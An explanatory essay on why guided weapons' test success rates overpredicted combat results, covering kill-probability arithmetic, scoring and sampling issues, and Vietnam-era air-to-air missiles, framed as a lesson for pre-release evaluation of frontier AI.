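# Precision weapons in tests and in combat, and what the difference implies for evaluating frontier AI before release

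## How a weapon's chance of success is measured and predicted

The test-to-combat gap is the difference between the success rate that engineers and officers predict from a weapon's tests and the rate its users see in war. The gap has repeatedly been large for guided weapons, which steer towards their targets after launch. The two best-documented cases are the air-to-air missiles that American fighters carried over Vietnam and the Patriot interceptor of the 1991 Gulf War, whose success rate analysts still dispute. The subject now matters outside the military too, because developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) make a similar inference. They test a model's capabilities and behaviour before release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation, and use the results to predict how it will behave once people are using it.

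### Kill probability and its stages

Analysts express a weapon's chance of success as its kill probability, or Pk, the chance that one launched weapon destroys its target. A Pk is close to meaningless unless analysts also state what they counted as a launch and what they counted as destruction.

A missile can fail in many places on its way to an aircraft. It may not be available, because a component died in storage or on the flight out. The launch may fail, if the motor does not light. Guidance may lose the target. The fuze, which sets off the warhead, may act early, late or never. And the warhead may go off in the right place and still leave the aircraft flying. Let p₁ to p₅ be the chances of getting through these five stages, each taken on the condition that all the earlier stages went well. The chance of getting through all five is then their product:

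Pk = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Military writers call the sequence of steps needed to attack a target a kill chain. *Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* (Adams, Kyer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six steps. Finding, locating and tracking the target each succeed with probability 0.9, and choosing a weapon, using it and assessing the damage each succeed with probability 0.8. The whole chain succeeds with probability 0.373.

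The product of several stage reliabilities falls faster than most people expect. Five stages at 0.93 give a Pk of about 0.70, while five at 0.63 give about 0.10, so reducing each stage's reliability by roughly a third makes the weapon seven times less likely to work. Each stage of the worse missile still works more often than not, and making one stage perfect while the other four stay at 0.63 would raise Pk only to 0.16.

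The guidance and warhead stages are less tidy than a yes or a no, since the chance of a kill depends on how far away the missile passes. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, treats kill probability as an average over miss distances. In his simplest case the weapon kills everything within a lethal radius R and nothing beyond it, and the aiming errors follow a bell curve centred on the target, with standard deviation σ in each direction. Then

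Pk = 1 − exp(−R² / 2σ²)

A warhead with a lethal radius of 10 metres and errors of 5 metres has a Pk of 0.86. If the errors double to 10 metres, the same warhead's Pk drops to 0.39. Washburn concedes that the all-or-nothing view of damage is often unrealistic, but adds that practically all analysis uses it.

Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives the exact overall rate when each stage's figure is conditional on the earlier stages and all the figures come from the same conditions of use. In practice, analysts often have separate averages from separate tests. Davis warns in *Probabilistic Dependencies in Combat Models* that multiplying planning factors together assumes an independence that may not exist. Suppose half of all shots take place in easy conditions, where each of five stages works 93% of the time, and half in hard conditions, where each works 63% of the time. Each stage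 then averages 0.78, and multiplying the five averages gives 0.29. The true rate is 0.40, the average of 0.70 in easy conditions and 0.10 in hard ones. Multiplying averages underestimates the success rate in this example, but in other cases it greatly overestimates it.

### What counts as a shot

The five-stage figures above include every missile the crew tries to fire. If the analyst counts only missiles that launched properly, the first two stages drop out, and the worse missile's chance of success rises from 0.10 to 0.25 even though the missile itself hasn't changed.

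A missile's launch envelope is the set of ranges, angles, speeds and altitudes within which its designers meant it to reach its target. *Tactical Formation*, a Navy flight-training text, describes the envelope as a three-dimensional region around the enemy aircraft that changes with both aircraft's speed, with altitude and with how hard the turn is. A pilot who fires from outside it will probably miss, so evaluators also have to judge whether to count such misses in the missile's record.

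In a hypothetical air campaign, crews pull the trigger 100 times and 80 missiles leave the aircraft. Of those, 50 are launched inside the envelope, and 16 of the 50 destroy their targets. None of the other 30 do. The success rate is 16% of trigger pulls, 20% of launches, and 32% of launches inside the envelope. If the crews fired the 80 missiles in pairs at 40 targets, the success rate is also 40% of targets. All four figures are correct. The officer who decides how many missiles to buy needs the first or second, and the engineer who wants to know whether the seeker works needs the third. But a forecast of combat results that uses the third figure assumes that pilots in combat will know where the envelope is and wait to fire until they are inside it.

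Missile defence can count success per target by treating all the interceptors fired at one incoming missile as a single event, called an engagement. If each of n interceptors has the same kill probability p and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Two interceptors with a kill probability of 0.5 each therefore have a 0.75 chance of destroying the missile. The chance of stopping every missile falls as more arrive. If the defender fires one interceptor at each of n missiles, the chance that none gets through is pⁿ, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) sets out. With a kill probability of 0.9 and ten incoming missiles, that chance is 35%.

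Firing more weapons helps less when they share a fault. Washburn distinguishes the scatter of individual shots from a bias common to all of them, such as a misaligned sight, which shifts the whole group of impacts away from the target. Davis gives an example from the 1970s, when American analysts were estimating how many missile silos would survive a Soviet attack. He assumes 1,000 silos, warheads with a reliability of 0.85, and a 0.65 probability that a working warhead destroys its silo. If two independent warheads were aimed at each silo, about 200 silos would survive. If both warheads rode on one missile and every reliability failure was a failure of the missile, about 254 would survive. If the first explosion always ruined the second warhead, nearly 450 would survive.

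A 2002 dispute over hit-to-kill interceptors, which destroy a warhead by colliding with it, shows how much a success rate can depend on which tests are in the denominator. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, director of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that interceptors succeeded in 88% of the tests that reached the "endgame", the last phase, in which the interceptor homes on its target. Lewis and Gronlund (2002) counted the same tests again in *An Assessment of the Missile Defense Agency's "Endgame Success" Argument*. They wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the programme, and worked from public information, so their classification of individual failures is open to argument. They use "midcourse" for systems that intercept mainly above the atmosphere.

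| Tests in the denominator | Hits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of all systems that reached the endgame, Kadish's count | 22 of 25 | 88% |
| Tests of all systems that reached the endgame, Lewis and Gronlund's count | 22 of 31 | 71% |
| Midcourse tests that reached the endgame, Lewis and Gronlund's count | 11 of 18 | 61% |
| All midcourse tests | 11 of 27 | 41% |

Kadish left out the earlier failures on the grounds that many came from engineering and integration problems, which better workmanship could fix. Lewis and Gronlund replied that the endgame failures had the same kind of cause. The infrared sensor's cooling had broken down in one endgame failure that Kadish left out and in the one midcourse endgame failure that he acknowledged. Lewis and Gronlund also observed that excluding every failure caused by a malfunction or an error would make the success rate 100%, because the testers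 had designed each test to succeed unless something broke. Their argument seems stronger, because success in war depends on the whole chain, including workmanship.

### Hits, intercepts and kills

The numerator also needs a careful definition. An intercept means that an interceptor reached its target and either struck it or detonated near it. A warhead kill means that the engagement destroyed the incoming missile's warhead or made it harmless. An intercept can happen without a warhead kill, because a missile broken in two may still carry its explosive to the ground, perhaps in a different place.

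A "hit" can also include a near miss. The glossary of the National Research Council's *Future Air Force Needs for Survivability* (2006) defines a weapon's lethality as the probability of a kill given a hit, and its hits include those by a proximity fuze, which sets off the warhead as it passes close to the target. For air-to-air missiles, the usual standard of destruction is the "K-kill", which Mcardle (2019), in *Estimating Endgame Effectiveness of Air-to-Air Missles*, defines as damage that makes the crew lose control of the aircraft within 30 seconds. By that standard, a missile fails if it forces a bomber to abandon its mission but the crew can still fly home and land an hour later.

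Even on an instrumented range, scorers disagree about whether a hit that fails to destroy its target is a success. In one test of the American ground-based midcourse system, the interceptor struck its target a glancing blow and did not destroy it. The Pentagon counted the test as a success, but its own director of operational testing, Michael Gilmore, scored it "a hit, but not a kill", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*. That document lists 8 successes in the system's 17 tests, while the Pentagon counted 9. Lewis and Gronlund report that in a sea-based test in January 2002, the interceptor apparently struck near the middle of a target missile more than ten metres long, and that the warhead of a real missile might well have survived. An intercept was not an official objective of that test, so a miss would not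 have been recorded as one.

### Developmental and operational tests

The United States divides weapons testing into developmental and operational tests. Developmental tests are used to check whether a system meets its technical specification, usually under controlled conditions. They involve much more than firing the weapon. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) lists component tests, modelling and simulation, and engineering tests of whole systems. Operational tests are used to check whether ordinary users can accomplish a mission with the weapon under conditions meant to resemble combat. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the traditional Air Force sequence, in which a system must pass the developmental phase before entering the operational phase, and returns to developmental testing if it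 fails the operational phase.

The two kinds of test can produce different success rates for the same missile, and both can be correct. A test with a specialist crew, a freshly checked missile and a target on a known course measures what the design can do. More of what has to work in combat is tested when a squadron crew fires a missile that has spent months in a magazine. A developmental success rate is therefore a poor forecast of success in combat. It was never meant as one, though people often quote it that way.

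Live firings are few because each one uses up a missile and often a target. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that the test programme for the MX, an American intercontinental missile of the 1980s, would use about three-quarters of all the missiles purchased. Even so, the first phase of operational testing, meant to establish the missile's accuracy and reliability, came to 24 firings over three years.

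### What a small sample can establish

If a missile's true failure rate is f, the chance that it succeeds in ten test shots out of ten is (1 − f)¹⁰. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 0.26, so ten straight successes show only, at the usual 95% confidence, that the missile fails no more than about 26% of the time. A missile that fails one time in four would still succeed in all ten shots in about one of every eighteen such tests.

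Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 10% takes 29 shots without a failure, and lowering it to 5% takes 59. Seven successes in ten shots are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. Some apparent gaps between test and combat results could therefore be due to chance.

These calculations assume that every shot is a trial of the same weapon in the same conditions. Test programmes rarely work that way, because engineers fix the faults they find. The first interception test of the Homing Overlay Experiment, an Army programme, failed in 1983 when a warm sensor swamped the flight computer with noise. Lewis and Gronlund record that for the next three tests the engineers raised the sensor's detection threshold, which changed the weapon, and heated the target, which changed the test. Only the fourth shot hit, and it is hard to say what success rate the four shots estimate.

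The National Academies' 1998 study of defence testing rejected simply pooling developmental firings with operational ones to make up for small operational samples. Pooling requires unreasonable assumptions, for instance that operational conditions have no effect on performance, when operational tests are meant to measure that effect. Adams and colleagues more modestly suggest estimating each stage of the chain from tests, then revising the estimates as data from operations come in. This makes use of the early data and shows which stages' estimates had to change, but the first users in combat still have to rely on the unrevised estimates.

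### External validity and the sources of a gap

More firings reduce the statistical uncertainty in a test result, but they cannot show that the result holds outside the test range. The degree to which a test result holds in the setting of use is called external validity. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) apply the idea to AI systems in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, asking whether the evidence extends to the people, circumstances, time periods and working practices in which a system will operate. They distinguish it from construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures the property its users claim to measure. A missile test can lack either kind of validity. Apart from luck, a gap between test and combat results can have three sources: test conditions unlike those of use, faulty scoring, and an opponent who adapts.

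Test conditions differ from operational use partly by design, because ranges have safety rules and engineers want to isolate faults. In the early ground-based midcourse tests, according to Lewis and Gronlund, the interceptor and target closed at as little as half the speed expected in operation, and a beacon or satellite receiver on the mock warhead supplied data that let the testers aim the interceptor almost straight at it. The agency acknowledged "limitations" and "artificialities". In a 1992 test of an earlier interceptor, ERIS, small departures from the plan were enough to cause a miss. A balloon decoy sat farther from the target than planned, and the sensor detected the target about 0.2 seconds late. The final manoeuvre needed at least 0.9 seconds, but the planners had allowed 0.8. The interceptor flew between the two objects and missed the target by several metres.

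Scoring errors can make a gap between predicted and combat performance appear or vanish with no change in how the weapon performed. Counting a touch as a kill in tests inflates the prediction and widens the gap, while generous scoring in combat hides it. Combat is much harder to score than tests because the target carries no instruments, the wreckage may lie in enemy territory, and the people who file the first reports are often those who fired. These errors are failures of construct validity, because the scorers have measured something other than destruction.

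An adapting opponent is the hardest of the three to test for. NDIA (2021), an American defence-industry association, explains in a tutorial on aircraft survivability that most of the practical work is finding ways to "break the chain". Weakening one link is enough. If a decoy cuts the guidance stage's chance of success from 0.93 to 0.10 and leaves the other four stages unchanged, a Pk of 0.70 falls to 0.07. The decoys in the midcourse tests were a weak check on this because, as Lewis and Gronlund point out, they looked very different from the warhead, and the defence knew beforehand what each object would look like. Testers can do better by appointing colleagues to play the enemy, but those colleagues can use only the tricks they think of, and they stop when the test ends. A real opponent keeps looking for new tricks for as long as the war lasts, so even a kill probability measured accurately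 in the first month may be out of date by the sixth.

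## What was tested and predicted before Vietnam, 1946 to 1965

After the Second World War, American air forces expected guns to lose most of their value at jet speeds. In April 1948, instructors at the Air Force's Air Tactical School taught that a pilot with machine guns had to come within 800 yards of a target to hit it. They calculated that if a fighter flying at 1,200 miles per hour met a bomber head-on and turned to follow it, the fighter would finish its turn about four miles behind. They concluded that only a guided missile would let a pilot destroy another aircraft from 10,000 feet away or more. *All the Missiles Work* (Fino, 2010) traces the Air Force's air-to-air weapons from the 1940s to the Vietnam War. Its title quotes General William Momyer, an influential believer in missiles.

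The first attempt at such a missile was the 625-pound JB-3. None of the first ten test missiles showed much promise, and the programme ended in September 1946. The unguided rockets that the Air Force used as a stopgap were no better. In 1956 two interceptors fired all 208 of their rockets at a runaway target drone, an old F6F Hellcat flying towards Los Angeles, and failed to shoot it down. The rockets started several brush fires, and the drone ran out of fuel and crashed harmlessly.

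Planners in the 1950s were preparing for formations of Soviet bombers carrying nuclear weapons. They expected no fighter escorts, because Soviet fighters could not carry enough fuel for the trip. According to *Freedom's Flying Snake*, an article on the Sidewinder's development, the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics thought a heavy missile was worth carrying only if it could hit a large bomber in straight flight from as far away as possible.

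### How the three missiles work

Hughes Aircraft built the AIM-4 Falcon for the Air Force, whose first Falcon squadron became operational in March 1956. Navy engineers at China Lake, California, developed the AIM-9 Sidewinder, which entered service the same year. Raytheon built the version of the AIM-7 Sparrow that the Navy deployed at sea in 1958.

The Sparrow and the first Falcons homed on radar echoes. The crew of the launching fighter had to find the target on radar and "lock on", so that the radar followed it automatically. A receiver in the missile picked up the radar beam's reflection from the target. If the direction from missile to target stays the same while the distance between them shrinks, the two will collide, so the missile measured any change in that direction and moved its fins to cancel it. The corrections are small against a bomber on a straight course, but against a fighter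 in a hard turn the direction keeps changing, and the missile has to turn hard as well.

Radar guidance works through cloud and from any side of the target. But the fighter's radar has to stay locked on until the missile arrives, and if it loses the target, the missile goes astray. Fino describes holding the lock as easy against a large aircraft on a steady course but exceedingly difficult against a small, manoeuvring one. The radars of the time also had trouble with low-flying targets because they could not separate the target's echo from the ground's.

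The Sidewinder homed on the heat of a jet exhaust. It needed no radar, and the pilot heard a growl in his headset when the seeker had found a heat source. The early seeker could detect the exhaust only from within a cone of about thirty degrees directly behind the target. An enemy pilot who turned sharply could keep an attacker out of the cone or escape a missile already in flight. The attacking pilot also had to be turning at less than 2 g (twice the force of gravity) at launch, or the missile would fail to steer toward the target.

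Hughes made both radar-guided and heat-seeking Falcons. Its engineers had to fit the missile into the internal weapons bay of the F-102 interceptor, and the guidance system's vacuum tubes left little space for a warhead. The Air Force had first asked for a missile that could destroy its target by exploding a hundred feet away, which would have required a 300-pound warhead. It settled for a warhead of 2.8 pounds, later five. The Falcon's fuze worked only on contact, so a near miss did no damage. The Sparrow and the Sidewinder also had proximity fuzes, but these could detonate a missile near the aircraft that had fired it, so the designers set a minimum range of about 3,000 feet.

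### Test results and predicted hit rates

The Falcon did badly in tests. In a March 1956 report, Air Force evaluators estimated that the radar-guided version had a 0.25 probability of a hit with one missile and 0.578 with a salvo of three. The second number is 1 − 0.75³, which is correct only if the three missiles fail independently, but all three depended on the same fighter's radar. The evaluators also warned that the complex fire control system might fail even if the missile was reliable. Testers launched 48 missiles between January and September 1956, and seven (15%) intercepted their targets.

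Many Falcon missiles were faulty before anyone fired them. At the Air Force's weapons centre in Yuma, Arizona, 37.5% of the missiles in storage failed their first inspection, and a later check found another 16.5% unfit. In January 1957 the Air Force withdrew an improved version of the radar-guided Falcon from service and returned it six months later, after Hughes, the manufacturer, had corrected some of its faults. In 1959 early heat-seeking Falcons failed all but one of their low-altitude tests, and Hughes then designed a better seeker. Testing found real faults, and Hughes repaired many of them.

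The predictions for the other two missiles were much higher. Fino reports that "euphoric" early test reports had led crews to expect a hit rate of 71% from the Sparrow and 68% from the Sidewinder. He cites pages 43 and 156 of *Clashes*, Marshall Michel's 1997 history of the air war over North Vietnam, rather than the test reports themselves. For either percentage, he doesn't give the number of shots or the altitude, or say whether specialists or ordinary squadron pilots fired the missiles. He does say that both services aimed most of their test missiles at high-flying targets that did not manoeuvre, and that the few people who challenged this were quickly overruled.

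The missing number of shots matters because it determines how precisely the hit rate is known. Five hits in seven shots and 71 hits in 100 both give a rate of 71%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 29% to 96% in the first case and 61% to 80% in the second.

Another figure in Fino's study is hard to reconcile with the 71%. He quotes the historian Glenn Bugos, who wrote that the Sparrow III's success rate in test flights was half the Sidewinder's. If the Sidewinder hit 68% of the time, the Sparrow hit 34%. Perhaps Bugos and Michel drew on different series of tests, or counted different shots as failures. Either figure is far above the 8% of Sparrows that hit during the bombing campaign of 1965 to 1968, according to CSBA's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*. The Sparrow therefore did much worse in combat than in tests whichever figure is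 right, but the 71% is an unreliable baseline for measuring how much worse.

### The Navy's forecast of an interception

Before the new fighters were ready, the Navy also tried to predict how often a whole interception would succeed. It mainly studied the F4H-1, which became the F-4 Phantom and later carried Sparrows and Sidewinders over Vietnam. *Design and Development Program for F4H-1 and F8U-3 Weapon Systems* (Waterman, 1957) divided an interception into four successive phases. A fighter had to be available, controllers had to direct it to within radar range, the crew had to turn a radar contact into a launch, and the missile had to guide to the target. With a 90% chance of success in each phase, about 66% of interceptions would succeed.

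*Summary of Navy Study Program for F4H-1 and F8U-3 Weapon Systems* (Loughmiller, Ryon and colleagues, 1958) calculated how often a fighter would get into position to launch a Sparrow missile after controllers had sent it towards a bomber with slightly inaccurate directions. It did not estimate what happened after launch. The target was the size of a B-47, an American jet bomber. For the results below, it flew straight at 50,000 feet, the same altitude as the fighter. The fighter flew at twice the speed of sound and used the existing radar.

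| Bomber's speed as a share of the fighter's | Approach from head-on | From 30° off the bomber's nose | From 60° off the nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46% | 52% | 0% |
| 80% | 48% | 73% | 44% |
| 45% | 69% | 86% | 85% |

The bottom row represented the bombers of the day, and the other two rows represented the faster bombers that the Navy expected. A fighter meeting a bomber as fast as itself would often fail to reach a position from which it could launch a missile. A better radar raised the head-on figure for that case from 46% to 75%.

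The analysts did consider a manoeuvring target. They assumed that the bomber would weave gently, at 1 g, because its main job was to deliver its own weapon, and they found that this made little difference. At 30,000 feet, against an equally fast bomber, the weave lowered the fighter's chance of success in a head-on attack from 45% to 42.5%. A combination of the weaves that were worst for the fighter lowered it to 33%, but the bomber crew would have needed to know the fighter's exact range and angle of approach to choose them. Assuming a gentle weave was sensible for a bomber, but a fighter pilot has no bomb run to protect and can turn as hard as his aircraft allows.

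Other results were less favorable. Light rain cut the radar's detection range from 12 or 13 nautical miles to 2.8. Loughmiller and colleagues found that a fighter limited to 3 g turns could not get into an early Sidewinder's launch zone behind a bomber as fast as itself. Their model included no delay for the pilot to react after the radar had locked on. Waterman had already warned that the study left out many difficulties of real operations, and that including them would reduce the predicted success rates "markedly".

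### Leaving the gun out of the F-4

At one stage of its design, the F-4 had four 20-millimetre cannon. In April 1955 the Navy decided that it wanted an all-weather interceptor, and Sparrow tests that August convinced its engineers that missiles would do the job better than guns. They first added the Sparrow to the planned cannon and rockets. Within a year it was the main weapon, and by 1957 the design no longer included the cannon.

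Bugos gives practical reasons for the choice. Missiles weighed less than the cannon they replaced, kept an expensive aircraft farther from the enemy, and spared the crew the manoeuvring needed to aim a gun. Engineers could also move guidance tasks between the aircraft and the missile as technology changed. According to Michel, many F-4 crews supported the decision. Few people noticed that the missiles' minimum range was roughly the maximum effective range of a cannon. An F-4 crew without a gun therefore had no weapon for a target closer than about 3,000 feet.

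On 24 September 1958, during the Taiwan Strait crisis, Taiwanese pilots flying American-built F-86 Sabres used Sidewinders to shoot down several Chinese MiG-17s. These were the first combat kills by guided air-to-air missiles. The engagement came too late to influence the Navy's decision about the gun, but it seemed to confirm the tests. It also went beyond them, because the pilots belonged to ordinary squadrons of a foreign air force and the targets were small fighters.

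The combat could not establish a hit rate, because pilots' claims of kills are uncertain evidence and a list of successes gives no rate without the number of missiles fired. The conditions were also unusually favorable to the Sidewinder. The MiG-17 could fly higher than the Sabre, and Chinese pilots had grown used to being safe above it. They had no reason to expect a missile from below and behind, and so little reason to turn. The surprise could not last, especially after an unexploded Sidewinder reportedly came back lodged in a MiG and Soviet engineers copied it. The combat showed that the missile could destroy a fighter whose pilot did not know he was in danger, which is much easier than hitting a fighter whose pilot knows.

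The Air Force had meanwhile left guns out of several of its own interceptors, and in 1957 it stopped developing guns for fighters. When it adopted the Navy's Phantom as the F-4C, it asked for seven changes, including softer tyres and a better radar display, but did not ask for a gun. Richard Catledge, then a colonel at the Pentagon, prepared a briefing on why fighters needed guns, mainly for fighting other aircraft. He recalled in 1987 that Momyer told him, "There will be a gun in the F-4 over my dead body." Catledge found that every officer on the requirements staff agreed with Momyer.

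### The limited evaluation of the F-4C

In January 1964 *Project Forecast*, a secret Air Force study of readiness for limited war, concluded that most of the service's tactical fighters were badly prepared. It made an exception for the F-4C, which it judged useful against fighters as well as bombers. It cited the aircraft's radar, which had an 85% chance of detecting a target with a radar reflection of five square metres at 34 miles, but detection is only the first step in the kill chain.

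The Air Force arranged a trial in which F-4C crews would fire missiles. The aircraft had already become operational at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida on 20 November 1963. On 1 August 1964 the 558th squadron, part of the wing at MacDill, received orders to carry out a "limited evaluation" of the F-4C's practical capabilities, deficiencies and limitations. Because an ordinary squadron was doing the flying, this was closer to an operational test than to a developmental one.

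Air-to-air firing had a low priority in the evaluation. The plan called for 46 Sparrow shots, but crews flew only 17 of the sorties. Problems with the aircraft or the targets limited them to four launches. Telemetry failed on all four missiles, so the evaluators could not score any of them. Crews fired no Sidewinders. In their draft report of December 1964, the evaluators nevertheless described the F-4C's ability to deliver air-to-air weapons as "somewhat apparent".

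Working telemetry would not have helped much, because even four hits in four shots are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true hit rate as low as 47%. The evaluation produced one useful warning in that 13 of the 17 sorties ended without a launch, though partly because of problems with the targets. On 10 December 1964, 18 F-4Cs from another squadron of the same wing landed on Okinawa, the first F-4Cs to deploy to the Pacific. Others reached Thailand the following April.

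### Evidence against the predictions

The Korean War might have prompted harder tests. American jet pilots there fought small, agile MiGs for control of the air. They had only brief chances to fire, so these fights resembled combat over Vietnam more closely than attacks on bombers did. But many Air Force leaders thought the war was an exception. Major General Emmett O'Donnell told Congress in 1951 that it was a "rather bizarre war" from which the service could learn bad habits.

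In his *Aerial Attack Study* of August 1964, Captain John Boyd, an Air Force tactician, objected more specifically that the cone from which a pilot could fire a Sidewinder shrank and changed shape when the target manoeuvred. A hit rate measured inside the cone behind a straight-flying drone is therefore weak evidence of how often a pilot will get inside the smaller cone behind a manoeuvring target, or whether his missile will hit from there.

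Pilots had limited practice at dogfighting. After two F-4 training accidents, Tactical Air Command, which trained and equipped the Air Force's fighter units, strictly limited how hard crews could manoeuvre. Senior officers saw little need for such practice if the job was to climb to a bomber's altitude, select a missile and fire. A Navy pilot recalled that the Navy's F-4 squadrons seldom practised dogfighting either.

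In 1965, Air National Guard pilots flew F-86H Sabres as stand-ins for the MiG-17 in trials known as Feather Duster. On 28 April, just over three weeks after North Vietnamese MiG-17s armed only with cannon had shot down two American F-105s, Tactical Air Command ordered the USAF Fighter Weapons School to find the best manoeuvres against such aircraft. *Air Combat Tactics Evaluation*, which appears to be the report on these trials, concluded that the F-4C and three other American fighters should avoid hard-turning fights with the MiGs at matched speeds. According to Michel's summary of the final report, the MiG-17 and the newer MiG-21 would both out-turn every American fighter at or below nine-tenths of the speed of sound, and their advantage would grow as the fight slowed.

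Feather Duster was limited because the testers used the Sabre as a substitute for a MiG, lacked performance diagrams for the Sabre, and studied manoeuvres rather than missile hit rates. The trials also did not settle the argument over the gun. After shooting down a MiG in July 1965, Captain Kenneth Holcombe warned that a gun on the F-4 would tempt crews into the low, slow fights that the Feather Duster testers had told them to avoid, although Captain Ronald Anderson, who flew in the same engagement, said he would like one. To many pilots, better missiles seemed the safer answer. But the trials did undermine the assumption behind the predicted hit rates, because enemy aircraft in this war would turn, usually better than the American ones.

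### Whether the tests were wrong

The main problem with most of the tests was that they measured something other than fights between fighters. The Navy's calculations concerned bombers, and its analysts stated their assumptions plainly. The Falcon firings correctly showed that the missile was poor. The 71% and 68% may have been fair estimates for targets flying high and straight, but nobody can confirm this without the original reports. The error was applying the results to fights between fighters, which is a failure of external validity.

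That explanation does not cover faults in the missile itself. A missile that has deteriorated in storage, or whose motor does not light, fails against a bomber just as it fails against a fighter. The Falcon inspections had shown how common such faults could be. The F-4C evaluation could have shown whether ordinary crews and aircraft had similar trouble with the Sparrow, but it produced no scored shots, and the Air Force sent the aircraft overseas anyway. The Sparrow might therefore have fallen well short of 71% even against the bombers it was built for.

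In 1955 it was reasonable to test an interceptor's missiles against targets that resembled bombers. But in August 1962 the Air Force formally required the F-4C to fight for control of the air, as well as to support troops and attack ground targets. From then on it needed to know how the missiles would perform against fighters, and it had more than two years to find out before its F-4Cs reached Thailand.

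## Missiles in combat over North Vietnam, 1965 to 1968

American crews first used guided air-to-air missiles in large numbers during Operation Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign against North Vietnam that ran from 1965 to November 1968. The first results were encouraging. On 17 June 1965, Navy F-4Bs shot down two MiG-17s with Sparrows. Over the whole campaign, however, 27 of the 340 Sparrows launched hit their targets, as did 29 of the 187 Sidewinders, according to CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington.

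The Air Force's Red Baron reports, which reconstructed the war's air battles, support the Sparrow count. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, draws on them and gives 26 kills in 331 firing attempts. Oddly, the other source counts more launches than Watts counts attempts, but both give a success rate of 7.9%. The Sidewinder count has weaker support. Angevine (2020), in *Adapting to Disruption*, and CSBA's *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* both put the rate at about 15%, but neither gives the number of missiles fired. A U.S. Navy review in 1968 estimated about one kill for every ten attempts to fire an air-to-air missile in such conditions.

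| Missile | Predicted hit rate | Shots in combat | Kills | Combat success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, CSBA's count | 71% | 340 | 27 | 8% |
| Sparrow, Watts's count | 71% | 331 | 26 | 8% |
| Sidewinder | 65% or 68% | 187 | 29 | 16% |
| Falcon (AIM-4D) | not given | 49 | 5 | 10% |

The Falcon in the table is an improved heat-seeking version that Air Force F-4Ds carried for ten months from May 1967. Watts counts 61 shots for the same five kills, which lowers the missile's kill rate to 8%. Fino gives the prediction for the Sidewinder as 68% and CSBA gives it as 65%. Both cite Michel's *Clashes*, so the difference is probably a copying error.

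Luck cannot explain differences this large. The Sparrow hit 27 times in 340 shots, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 11% for its true hit rate. The Sidewinder's interval is about 11% to 21%. A Phantom carried four Sparrows. If the missiles failed independently, firing all four at one target would succeed 99% of the time with a 71% chance of a kill per missile, but 28% of the time with a 7.9% chance. Duddy (2025) writes in *Air-to-Air missile reliability problems during the air war over North Vietnam* that it often took several missiles from more than one aircraft to bring down a single MiG.

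### How testers and claims boards kept score

Angevine attributes the 71% to operational tests and says the Sparrow's earlier development tests produced kill rates of 80% to 90%. Many of the target drones, besides flying high and straight, carried equipment that strengthened their radar echoes. The testers stored and maintained the missiles with unusual care. When one failed, they blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test rather than the design. Angevine does not say whether they also left those failures out of the calculation. If they did, the 71% was too high even for drones.

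The combat figures have their own weaknesses. *Aces and Aerial Victories* (Futrell, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 1976) reports that the Air Force entered the war with no procedure for judging claims of enemy aircraft shot down, and that its crews had shot down at least 16 MiGs before it adopted one in November 1966. Under the new rules, a board counted a MiG as destroyed if it crashed, exploded, broke up, caught fire, lost a part it needed to fly or got into a position it could not recover from, or if its pilot bailed out. A witness, gun-camera film, wreckage or other positive intelligence had to support the claim.

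Crews often overestimate their kills in good faith. CSBA reports that American F-86 pilots in Korea claimed 45 victories between December 1950 and July 1951, while the opposing Russian units lost 19 MiGs. If crews over Vietnam overestimated as much, the Sparrow's real success rate would be about 3%. The claims boards may have rejected some mistaken claims, but any they accepted would make the gap between test and combat results wider than the table shows.

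Pilots could also fail to notice that a missile had hit. On 26 April 1966 Major Paul Gilmore fired a Sidewinder at a MiG-21, thought it had missed, and fired two more. The second missed and the third flew into the MiG's tailpipe. His wingman, whose radio had failed for a time, later told him that the first missile had crippled the MiG and that its pilot had ejected. Gilmore's fourth missile missed another MiG. His four shots produced two hits and one kill, so his success rate was 50% counting hits or 25% counting kills.

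Analysts had few instrument readings to settle such questions because most combat aircraft carried no test instruments, according to the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's *Air-to-Air Encounters in Southeast Asia* (1967), the first Red Baron volume. The investigators relied mainly on interviews with the crews, whose names they removed to encourage frank answers. They had first collected the commands' own tallies of air combat, but these disagreed, partly because the commands defined an encounter differently.

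### The fight of 10 July 1965

The Air Force's F-4Cs scored their first kills on 10 July 1965, when four of them, led by Major Richard Hall, fought two MiG-17s that were harassing American bombers near Hanoi. Each Phantom carried four Sparrows and four Sidewinders. The crews picked up the MiGs on radar at 33 miles, but they had to identify them by eye before firing, and by then they were too close to use the Sparrows. Fino describes the rest of the fight from the crews' reports.

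Captains Kenneth Holcombe and Arthur Clark lost their radar in the hard manoeuvring, so their Sparrows would have been useless anyway. They tried to fire all four Sidewinders, but two failed to launch. One of the others produced a large fireball at the MiG or just to its right, the other exploded slightly to the MiG's right, and the MiG went down.

Captains Thomas Roberts and Ronald Anderson attacked the second MiG. Their first Sidewinder flew past the MiG's tail and exploded four to six feet from its left wingtip, but the plane kept flying. Roberts fired the next one in haste, before he heard the seeker's tone in his headset, and it had no effect. The third tracked well and exploded just short of the tail. Roberts saw no debris, so he fired the fourth. Anti-aircraft fire then forced him to turn away, and neither man saw where the missile went. The Air Force credited them with the kill.

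Eight attempted shots brought down two MiGs, a success rate of 25%. The rate is 33% counting only the six missiles that launched, and 40% counting only the five that launched with a proper tone. Hall described the fight as "a schoolbook exercise", although three of the four aircraft had radar trouble that day, and in one of them the two crewmen could not speak to each other.

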